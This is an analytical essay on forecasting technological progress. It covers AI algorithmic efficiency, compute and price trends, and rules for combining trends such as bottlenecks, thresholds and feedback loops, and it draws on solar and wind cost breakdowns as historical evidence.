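An algorithm is *scale-dependent* if its benefit changes with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new design might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A company that adopted the design and then enlarged its runs would keep getting more efficient without inventing anything else.

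*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested for this effect by training small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which underlies current models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating the curves gives a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 training runs. By 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers would account for a 352-fold gain, out of a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012.

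These results also suggest that algorithmic progress may be less smooth than it appears. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small improvements, which would tend to average out into a smooth trend. In the experiments, however, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, the apparently smooth trend came largely from steady growth in computation, and forecasters should allow for long periods of little algorithmic progress and occasional jumps.

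The evidence for the large gains is limited. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the fitted slopes would change those figures considerably. The experiments also didn't test better data or post-training. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation for recent progress, because models improved while training computation grew little.

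Scale dependence makes the split between hardware and software partly arbitrary. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so effective compute has grown tenfold. There are two reasonable ways to divide that growth:

- The company used three times as many operations, so hardware gets a factor of 3 and algorithms get the remaining 3.3.
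- The company tests its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale and finds them worth 2.5 times as much computation. Algorithms then get a factor of 2.5, and hardware gets the remaining 4.

The factors in both divisions multiply to ten. The divisions differ by a factor of 1.33 only because the company improved its methods and enlarged its training run at the same time. Davidson expects this overlap to be small when companies compare models every few months. It can be much larger in historical estimates that use a decade-old method as the baseline.

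The choice of baseline can even determine whether algorithms appear to improve at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model at a time. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

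The 63% algorithmic rate assumes that computation grows 4.1-fold a year. If the gain follows a power law, as the fitted curves do, slowing that growth to 2.5-fold would reduce the rate to about 37% a year. With no growth in computation, the rate would fall to zero.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year (Roodman, *The plunging price of thought*, 2026). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that this is about four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

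AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. Token prices can mislead, because a model with cheaper tokens may need many more of them to solve the same problem. The study instead uses the cost of reaching a given score. Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, explains that the study plots how each model's performance rises with the money spent on answering. Overlaying these curves shows the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date.

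The price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster in some cases than in others. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for about 0.04 cents, a fall of roughly 80-fold a year, or six times the 13-fold average. Earlier Epoch AI work found falls of between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at five- to tenfold a year, and cites another study that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. The 13-fold average may therefore not apply to the particular task a forecaster is interested in.

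Price is also an imperfect measure of technical progress, because companies can cut prices by accepting lower profits and can later raise them again. The price trend covers performance levels that models have already reached, so it does not show how fast the cost of training the next frontier model will change.

### How double counting arises

A fall in the price of a fixed level of performance already includes the gains from better chips and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues add that it also reflects price competition and more efficient ways of running models. A forecaster who multiplies the 13-fold annual fall by 1.49 for chips and 3 for algorithms therefore counts those gains twice. The result is a 58-fold fall each year, and after five years the forecast fall is about 1,800 times too large.

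According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), *The Price of Progress* isolates algorithmic progress by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This gives an estimate of about threefold a year.

A less obvious mistake is to confuse two trends that both grow 2.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues' figure is growth in investment, so they are right to multiply it by 1.49, the yearly growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's figure is growth in the computing power of chips sold, which already includes better chips. Multiplying it by 1.49 counts the chip gains twice and makes a five-year forecast about seven times too high. Dividing Epoch AI's figure by 1.49 suggests that spending on the chips themselves has grown only about 1.7-fold a year.

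Writing out the units prevents most such errors. Dollars multiplied by operations per dollar give operations, and operations multiplied by the efficiency gain give effective operations. A trend in operations already includes changes in operations per dollar, so multiplying by them again would count them twice.

Algorithmic gains can overlap in ways that their units don't show. Most efficiency estimates already include gains from better data, so a separate factor for data would count those gains twice. Individual improvements can overlap too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but a model that combined the improvements achieved only 7.9-fold.

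### The trends side by side

The ranges below are the published ones and describe uncertainty about past rates, except where the table notes otherwise.

| Trend | Yearly growth | Range | Record | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Not given | Since 2023 | Rises in spurts with each chip generation |
| Computing capacity sold per quarter | 2.5× | Not given | Since 2024; about 6× in 2023 | Estimated from company accounts; possible lull between generations |
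| Installed computing capacity | 3.3×; 2.6× in the latest year | 2.7× to 4.1× (90%) | Since 2022 | Average includes the 2023 boom |
| Computation in frontier training runs | 5× | 4× to 6× (90%) | Since 2020 | Developers often do not disclose it |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5× | Not given | Not given | Excludes most other AI spending |
| Computing spending at Anthropic and OpenAI | 4× and 3× | Not given | Since 2023 for Anthropic | Only two companies |
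| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Not given | Since August 2024 | One site sets each record |
| Power for the largest training run | No single rate | 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030 (projection) | Not given | Omits local delays in grid connection |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3×; perhaps 10× with post-training | 2× to 6×; 2× to 50× with post-training | 2012 to 2023 for the longest language-model estimates | Depends on data, scale and baseline |
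| Price of fixed performance | 13× fall | 9× to 900× across performance levels in earlier work | Since 2023 | Includes chips, algorithms and competition |

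## Combining the trends: multiplication, bottlenecks, thresholds and feedback

A forecaster who has measured AI's separate trends still has to choose a rule for combining them. Forecasters usually multiply the growth rates, which suits effective compute. In other cases the components add, or one of them limits the rest. The choice of rule affects both the central forecast and the size of its likely error.

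### Factors that multiply

When factors multiply, as they do in effective compute, their drifts add up. Volatilities don't simply add, because a good surprise in one factor can offset a bad one in another. For two factors with volatilities K₁ and K₂, the yearly change in the logarithm of the product has this variance:

K₁² + K₂² + 2ρK₁K₂

Here ρ is the correlation between the two factors' yearly shocks. If the shocks are independent, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. If they always move together, ρ is 1 and the variance equals (K₁ + K₂)², so the volatilities add. With more factors, the formula has one squared term for each factor and one correlation term for each pair.

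Suppose chip performance per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency have drifts of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1, which add up to 2.3, or about tenfold growth a year. Suppose their volatilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. These volatilities are illustrative, because AI's records are too short to measure them well. The squared terms add up to 0.42, and the three pairs add another 0.58ρ if every pair has the same correlation ρ. The last column of the table applies the earlier error formula to a five-year forecast based on five past changes, without autocorrelation.

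| Correlation between factors | Yearly standard deviation | One-standard-deviation surprise in a year | Typical five-year error, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | Factor of 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | Factor of 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Factor of 2.7 | 1.4 |

Even with perfect correlation, the five-year forecast is typically early or late by less than a year and a half, but that timing error corresponds to a factor of about 24 in the quantity being forecast.

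The most volatile factor contributes most of the uncertainty. If shocks are independent, knowing future chip performance exactly would reduce the yearly standard deviation only from 0.65 to 0.64, while knowing the future of algorithms would reduce it to 0.41.

### Whether more factors make forecasts better or worse

The same algebra shows what happens as the number of factors grows. Suppose a technology has n factors, each with drift μ and volatility cμ, and every pair has correlation ρ. The total drift is nμ, and the variance is c²μ² × n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Dividing the standard deviation by the total drift gives the relative error:

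c × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

A technology with a single factor has a relative error of c, so the square root gives the fraction of that error that remains.

| Number of factors | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 71% | 82% |
| 6 | 41% | 61% | 76% |
| 20 | 22% | 54% | 72% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 71% |

Adding factors therefore reduces relative error, but with correlation ρ between factors, the error cannot fall below √ρ times that of a single factor. This is because shocks that affect every factor do not average out. At a correlation of 0.5, six factors reduce the error only as much as 1.7 independent ones would.

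Absolute error grows at the same time. Six factors with a correlation of 0.5 have a combined volatility 4.6 times that of one factor, while their combined drift is six times as large. Combining the factors therefore increases the error in the ratio between outcome and forecast, but reduces the error measured in years of progress because the factors' errors partly cancel.

This result depends on volatility being proportional to drift. The 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied roughly fit that assumption, but they were whole technologies rather than component curves. Their fitted curve is also weak evidence about how correlated the factors are. If fast technologies were fast only because they had more independent factors, volatility would rise as the improvement rate to the power 0.5. If the factors were perfectly correlated, the exponent would be 1. The fitted exponent is 0.72, with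 a standard error of 0.06, but it can't be converted directly into a correlation because technologies also differ in how fast each factor improves.

Components can be correlated even if their engineering has little in common. Hard disks, for example, rely on different physics from transistors, but Farmer and Lafond point out that computers need both, which ties the two technologies closely together. In AI, the same investors pay for chips, buildings and researchers.

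Measuring the correlation requires more data than AI forecasters have. With ten yearly changes, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.9. Calculating the error band for several assumed correlations is safer than relying on one estimate.

### Costs that add

The cost of a product is usually the sum of the costs of its parts, so taking logarithms does not simplify it. The total cost changes at a percentage rate equal to the average of the parts' rates, weighted by each part's current share of the cost. As the fast-improving parts get cheaper, their shares shrink, and the average moves towards the rate of the slowest-improving part.

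If a product has two parts that each make up half its cost, and one gets 50% cheaper every year while the other gets 5% cheaper, the total cost falls by 27.5% in the first year. In the sixth year it falls by only 6.7%, because by then the slower-falling part makes up 96% of the cost. Extending the first year's rate would put the cost after ten years at 4% of its starting value, but it would actually be 30%. The total's decline slows even though each part keeps falling at a constant rate, so a forecaster who sees only the total could mistake the slowdown for a structural break.

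Early on, shocks to the two parts partly average out, but later nearly all of the total's volatility comes from the slow part.

Ferioli and colleagues propose a *component-learning hypothesis*, that the steady fall in a product's cost may come from only one or a few of its parts. They tested it on published gas turbine prices that span about a thousandfold increase in cumulative production. A straight line on a logarithmic chart, in which the price falls 13% with each doubling of cumulative production, accounts for 95% of the variation in price. A two-part curve, in which 80% of the cost falls 24% per doubling and the other 20% stays fixed, accounts for 97%.

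From the same starting cost, both curves fall to about 25% of it after a thousandfold increase. After another thousandfold increase, the straight line falls to 6% and the two-part curve to 20%. Past prices are barely any help in choosing between these forecasts, which differ by more than a factor of three. Data on the turbine's parts could help, but Ferioli and colleagues did not examine the parts and chose the 20% share because it fitted the prices best.

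How much a part can improve also depends on how much of it has already been produced. Wind turbines use a tiny share of the steel that the world has ever made, so building more of them will hardly make steel cheaper. Manufacturers have much less experience with light rotor blades, so those can still improve quickly. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* warns of a related problem with solar power. Modules now make up a much smaller share of a system's cost than they once did, so applying their rate of improvement to the whole system will probably give the wrong answer.

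Adding up the costs of a technology's parts can also understate progress, because it misses gains in performance. A better wind turbine blade can cost more to make and still produce cheaper electricity by catching more wind. In data that Ferioli and colleagues cite on wind power, each doubling of cumulative capacity or production cut turbine manufacturing costs by about 7%, installed costs by 9% and the cost of electricity by 13%.

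The computation needed for different parts of a process can add up, just as monetary costs do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers AI development that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI systems help to improve. If each algorithm uses half the computation, making one of them ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Even an infinite improvement would only double it. The result is a *growth spurt*, in which progress is fast until the other algorithm accounts for most of the computation.

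Spurts also end when an algorithm approaches a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

### When the scarcest input sets the limit

When costs add together, they slow progress gradually. In a strict bottleneck, the scarcest input limits output, and progress can slow abruptly. A data centre with enough chips to use 300 megawatts but a grid connection for only 100 megawatts can run only a third of its chips, and buying more chips does not help.

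Suppose the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and the supply of power 1.5-fold, and there is at first three times as much power as the chips need. If each chip's power use stays the same, computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year for a little over two years and then slows to 1.5-fold. A forecaster could not foresee the slowdown from capacity's past drift and volatility alone, and would have to find out how much spare power there was.

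Bottlenecks also make trend-based forecasts too high on average. Suppose a result needs three independent inputs, and each has an even chance of reaching its projected level. The chance that all three do so is one in eight, and with six inputs it is one in 64. If each input is typically off by 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the median output is about 34% below the trend with three inputs and 46% below it with six. Correlation reduces this bias because when inputs move together, one is less likely to fall far below the others, but it increases the error when factors multiply.

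Most pairs of inputs fall between these extremes. Economists describe them with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either eventually limits output. When σ is zero, the scarcest input alone determines output.

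Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this measure to ask whether AI systems that do research would run short of computation for experiments. They represent research effort as

(γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the computation available for research, L is intellectual labour from people or AI, and γ is the weight on computation. Suppose the weights are equal and AI increases labour 1,000-fold while computation stays fixed. At σ = 1, where the formula becomes a simple product of powers, research effort rises 32-fold. At σ = 0.5, it only doubles, and no further increase in labour would raise it above twice its original level.

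To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies changed their ratio of computation to staff between 2014 and 2024, as computation became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which would give a 330-fold increase in the example above. But larger models may need larger experiments. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models each company could run, they got −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

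The first estimate implies that computation would hardly limit AI researchers, while the second implies that it would stop them almost completely. The dataset has only 27 observations, too few to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research always used a third as much computation as training. The exact ratio does not matter if it stayed constant, but they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, which suggests that the assumed ratio was far too low, at least for that year.

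Two inputs can also appear to multiply until one of them stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme version of scale-dependent algorithms:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability equals the square of whichever is smaller, algorithm quality or training computation. If both rise from 10 to 20, capability rises from 100 to 400, as it would if the two were multiplied. But if training computation stays at 10, capability stays at 100 even if algorithm quality reaches 1,000. Data from a period in which both inputs grew together could not distinguish this rule from multiplication.

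Developers might respond to a shortage of computation by looking for different algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that growing computing capacity has led companies to favour methods that work at large scale. If capacity were fixed, they might find more ways to improve small training runs, as university researchers already do. Algorithmic progress would then partly make up for a slowdown in spending, so the two would be negatively correlated. The evidence does not yet show how large this effect would be.

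### A model of trial and error

The rules so far take each component's trend as given. McNerney and colleagues' model shows how trial and error could produce such trends when the parts of a design affect one another.

A dependency matrix, which engineers call a design structure matrix, has a row and a column for each of the design's n components. A mark in row i and column j means that changing component j also changes the cost of component i. The paper gives the example of a car's brake system with 13 components. A component and the others it affects form a cluster. Each attempt at improvement draws new random costs for the components in one cluster, and succeeds only if their total cost falls.

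In a simple model, a single component's cost c starts at 1, and each attempt to improve it produces a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attempt succeeds if the new cost is lower than c. The chance of that is c, so improvements become harder to find as the cost falls. A success halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per attempt is c × c/2, or c²/2. The average cost after t attempts is exactly 1/(1 + t), so it reaches a tenth after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99.

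Larger clusters are harder to improve because several random costs must together come out low. If every component's cost has fallen to a tenth of its maximum, an attempt to improve an isolated component succeeds one time in ten, while an attempt on a component that affects three others succeeds about one time in 940. If every cluster has d components, the expected fall in the cost c per attempt is proportional to c^(d+1), and the cost eventually falls in proportion to t^(−1/d).

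In the general model, the chance of drawing a cost below some small value c is proportional to c^γ, where a higher γ means that components are harder to improve. The total cost then eventually falls in proportion to t^(−α), with

α = 1/(γd*)

where d* is the *design complexity*. If every cluster is the same size, d* is that size. Otherwise, a component may belong to several clusters, and the smallest offers the easiest way to improve it. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly, and the size of that cluster is d*. With γd* equal to 1, cost halves each time the number of attempts doubles. With γd* equal to 3, it falls by about 21%, close to the 20% often found in manufacturing.

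The number of components does not affect the long-run rate because it does not appear in the exponent. With more components, each gets fewer attempts, so the slow early period lasts longer. A technology with many components but few connections between them can improve faster than a smaller, more connected one.

Progress is smoother when several components limit it together, as in the steady simulated design described earlier. In that design, each of the four slowest components was easiest to improve through a cluster of two, which gives an exponent of 1/2.

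In the design that improved in large steps, the slowest component could only be changed as part of a cluster of four, while the next slowest needed a cluster of only two, so attempts to improve the slowest nearly always failed. After a drop in cost, other components briefly made up more of the total, and progress was faster during that time. In a third design, two components both limited progress, and the pattern of improvement was in between.

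The error band based on a random walk suits the steady design much better than the one that improves in large steps. A forecaster with ten years of data from a flat period would estimate low drift and low volatility, and would be unprepared for the next drop. A forecaster whose data included a drop would expect too much progress in the following years.

The model predicts cost from the number of attempts, while most forecasts use calendar time. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, connect the two by arguing that inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. If the total number of attempts, t, grows at a constant rate k, a cost proportional to t^(−α) falls exponentially at rate αk. For example, if total attempts grow 50% a year and α is 1/3, cost falls about 13% a year. If the number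 of attempts per year stopped growing, each further halving of the cost would take longer than the last.

In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), Basnet and Magee tested whether technologies with more connections between components improve more slowly. Detailed dependency matrices are rare, so the researchers searched patents for conflicts between components. They read 60 patents to find words that tend to accompany these conflicts, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", and narrowed the list to six keywords to count across 27 areas of technology. Improvement rates in these areas ranged from 3% to 65% a year.

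The rates correlated at 0.56 with the inverse of the keyword count, which would account for about 31% of their variation. This supports the prediction, but the measure is crude. The word "problem", for instance, can describe either a conflict between parts or the task an invention is meant to solve.

Real engineers also do better than random search because they learn from earlier attempts and can change which components affect which. In the model, a redesign that reduced d* from 4 to 2 would double the exponent, causing a structural break in the cost trend. A forecaster who knows how a technology's parts interact may therefore have some warning of a change that the cost record does not show.

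### Jumps at a threshold

Two smooth trends can combine to produce a sudden jump if one of them has to pass a threshold before the other counts. Grace (2020) describes such a case in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey of historical jumps. Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving in speed and range, but their speed did not count towards the transatlantic record until they could fly roughly 1,600 miles without stopping.

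The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, they took about 16 hours and averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

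AI Impacts, which carried out the survey, calculates that the flight equalled about 350 years of progress at the previous rate, partly because ships had improved slowly. The flight's average speed was about 122 miles an hour, so aeroplanes had become roughly four times as fast in 16 years, or about 9% faster each year. At that rate, the jump in the record equalled only 16 years of progress. The record could therefore jump in 1919 without any unusual change in the speed or range of aeroplanes that year.

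Misjudging when a technology will cross a threshold can cause a large but temporary forecast error. Suppose someone had forecast the speed of aeroplanes correctly but expected them to gain the range to cross the Atlantic a year late, in 1920. Their forecast for the 1919 crossing speed record would have been too low by a factor of four, but the error would have disappeared a year later. In a random walk, by contrast, shocks are permanent.

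Past transatlantic records alone gave forecasters no reason to expect the jump, but they could have expected it by following the speed and range of aeroplanes. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cover even the shortest distance across the Atlantic. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, so people could have predicted that weapon delivery times would drop suddenly once rockets had enough range. Early missiles cut the journey between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

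AI tasks with many steps can have a similar threshold. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% reliability it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Gradual gains in reliability at each step can therefore look like a sudden improvement to someone who records only completed tasks. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the rise may be less steep.

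### Feedback

The calculations so far assume that the output doesn't affect the inputs. But better AI models can help researchers find better algorithms, and they bring in revenue that companies spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe these feedback loops using elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total effect.

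Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability makes researchers produce improvements 0.8% faster. That loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Past discoveries also affect the pace of new ones directly, because researchers can build on them but also use up the easiest ideas. If this direct elasticity is 0.3, the total E is 0.7. With the amount of human labour and computation fixed, the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to

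(algorithmic efficiency)^(E − 1)

At E = 0.7, the growth rate halves each time efficiency rises tenfold. At E = 1, the growth rate stays constant, and above 1 it rises even without any increase in outside inputs. Using a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's feedback is currently too weak to produce this acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

The total can change as AI improves, because a bottleneck can weaken a feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI provides more research labour per unit of computation, while more capable AI also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If tasks are done one after another and people's tasks take 20% of the time, the whole process speeds up only fivefold even if AI does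 its part instantly. Reducing people's share to 10% would raise that limit to tenfold. Two advances that add equally to effective compute could therefore speed up research by very different amounts.

Economic loops can relieve some bottlenecks. If a company's models improve, payments from its customers may fund more computation and data, which would improve the models further. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, growth can accelerate if the research and economic loops are strong enough together, even if each is too weak alone. A forecaster who tests each loop separately could miss the acceleration.

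Feedback also makes forecast errors more persistent, even if it is too weak to cause acceleration. Suppose half of any surprise in one year's growth carries over to the next through extra revenue and faster research. A surprise that raises log output by 0.20 in the first year then adds another 0.10 in the second and 0.05 in the third, and its total effect approaches 0.40.

With the earlier yearly standard deviation of 0.65 and a known drift, the typical five-year error is a factor of about 4 without this feedback and about 11 with it. Bad surprises also persist, because a disappointing model can reduce revenue and therefore the computation available for its successors.

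Feedback can also dampen growth. If AI's growth provokes public opposition, that opposition can slow data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 US data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Such reactions would tend to pull unusually fast growth back towards its previous trend.

A single surprise can spread through these loops to several components at different times. An unexpectedly good model might raise revenue within months, lead to new chip orders the following year, and add data-centre capacity two years later. A forecaster who compares the components' surprises year by year could therefore find little correlation, even though they all have the same cause. Comparing changes over several years would reveal more of the correlation, but a record of five or six years contains only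 two or three non-overlapping periods of that length. Forecasters can instead simulate the components together, with explicit delays, and see how much the error band widens under different assumptions about feedback.

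## Forecasting the whole or the parts: the record in solar panels, batteries and nuclear power

A forecaster can estimate a technology's cost in ten years by extrapolating its total cost, or by forecasting each part separately and combining the results. The first method needs only the history of the total, while the second needs data on each part over the same years, a formula that links the parts, and an estimate of how their forecast errors are correlated. Forecasting the parts can reveal that one of them has stopped improving or is close to a physical limit. Energy technologies offer some of the best evidence for comparing the two methods, because researchers have broken down their past costs in detail.

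### When the two methods disagree

If the parts multiply to give the whole, forecasting the parts separately gives the same central forecast as forecasting the whole, because the parts' average logarithmic growth rates add up to that of the whole. Suppose chip performance per dollar has doubled in five years and spending has risen tenfold. Extending both trends for another five years and multiplying them gives a further 20-fold rise in the computation bought, as does extending the trend in computation directly. Splitting the trend helps only if the forecaster has a longer record for one part or knows something about its future, such as which data centres are already under construction.

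If the parts are costs that add up to the total, extending each part at its own past rate gives a higher forecast than extending the total at its past rate, because the parts whose costs fall most slowly make up a growing share of the total. The two forecasts agree only if every part has changed at the same rate.

A forecaster who knew exactly how the parts behave and affect one another could never do worse, on average, by using that knowledge. But forecasters have to estimate each part's trend from a short record, and the errors can outweigh the benefit of the extra detail. Suppose a shortage has tripled the price of one material in five years, and the material now makes up 20% of a product's cost. Extending that trend for ten more years multiplies the material's price by nine, so the forecast has the material alone costing 1.8 times as much as the whole product does today.

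Baumgärtner (2025) faced the same problem when forecasting the cost of renewable electricity in different countries for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*. A separate model for each country would have had too many quantities to estimate from the available data, so Baumgärtner fitted one model to all the countries together.

### Solar modules

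Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, worked out why solar modules became cheaper. Their formula adds the costs of silicon, other materials, and items that depend on factory size, such as labour, electricity and equipment. It then divides the total by the module's power output and by the yield, the share of production the factory does not discard. They applied the formula to 1980, 2001 and 2012.

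Dividing a cost decline among its causes is difficult when they all change at once. A more efficient module, for example, spreads all three kinds of cost over more watts. Kavlak and colleagues chose a representative value for each cost, between its starting and ending values, and multiplied it by the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial efficiency. For 1980 to 2001, the three representative values add up to about $12.33 a watt. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, which gives a logarithm of 0.49, so efficiency accounts for about $6 of the $25 decline.

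In 2015 dollars, the cost of a solar module fell from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. The table gives each cause's share of the decline. A negative share means the cause raised costs.

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Amount of silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
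| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

Total cost fell by about 9% a year in the first period and 11% in the second, even though the main cause changed from efficiency to factory size. A typical factory's yearly output grew from 1 megawatt of modules in 1980 to 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that costs fell relatively steadily because many causes contributed. But data from only three years cannot show what happened in between, and yearly solar prices were volatile.

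The shares for the full period give little weight to recent causes, because $25 of the $28 decline came before 2001. On a logarithmic scale, 40% of the decline came after 2001. Weighting the two periods this way raises the share of the decline attributed to larger factories from 11% to about 19%.

These figures also allow a small test of forecasting on past data. Suppose a forecaster in 2001 had extended the 1980–2001 rates to 2012, once for the total cost and once for each of the three kinds of cost.

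| Cost per watt | 1980 | 2001 | Forecast for 2012 | Actual 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $10.88 | $0.56 | $0.12 | $0.14 |
| Other materials | $9.17 | $1.19 | $0.41 | $0.56 |
| Costs that depend on factory size | $9.01 | $2.33 | $1.15 | $0.38 |
| Total, from the parts | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.67 | $1.08 |
| Total, extended directly | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.46 | $1.08 |

The direct forecast is 35% too high and the forecast from the parts is 55% too high. Silicon and other materials cost more than forecast, but the costs that depend on factory size fell 15% a year after 2001, compared with 6% before. To do better with the parts, the forecaster would have had to foresee that factories would grow 75-fold. This is a single case with one starting date, so it cannot show which method is generally better.

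Trends in the parts can also depend on other industries. Before 2000, chipmakers used more than 80% of the world's purified silicon, and solar manufacturers mostly bought wafers that chipmakers had rejected. Solar demand overtook chip demand around 2006, during a shortage that raised silicon prices sharply, and by 2012 about 90% of the supply went to solar cells. The price trend from the years when solar manufacturers relied on rejected wafers was a poor guide to prices once they became the main buyers of silicon. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry account for at most about 23% of the decline in module costs from 1980 to 2012.

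Different cost formulas can give different explanations of the same decline in solar panel costs. For 1980 to 2001, Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8% of the decline to larger factories, while an earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% to them. Nemet treated all costs as dependent on factory size and left out materials other than silicon. A forecaster who relied on Nemet's breakdown would have paid more attention to factory size, which mattered most in the following decade.

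A breakdown can show which parts have little room left to improve. Yield had reached 95% by 2012, so it could add very little more. The limits of the other parts are harder to judge. Kavlak and colleagues calculated what would happen if yield reached 100%, factories grew tenfold and every other variable improved by 25% from its 2012 value. The cost would fall to 44% of its 2012 level, or about 48 cents a watt. Baumgärtner puts the module cost in 2023 at 26 cents, in 2020 dollars. The calculation gave no date, so it was not a failed forecast, but the improvements it considered were too small to account for the later fall in cost. Extending the 1980–2012 rate of decline in total cost would have given 35 cents for 2023, which is closer.

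### Solar and wind electricity

A module is only one part of a solar power plant. In a chapter written with Farmer, Baumgärtner forecasts the *levelised cost of electricity*, the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime:

(investment × yearly capital charge + yearly operating cost) / yearly electricity output

The capital charge is the share of the investment that investors must recover each year, including their return. Baumgärtner also splits the investment into the main equipment (the module or wind turbine) and everything else, such as installation and permits.

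For solar power, the costs of both parts of the investment have fallen by about 12% a year, so forecasting them separately hardly changes the result. For wind power, turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the other investment costs have not fallen in almost three decades. This may be because turbines have become larger and therefore harder to install.

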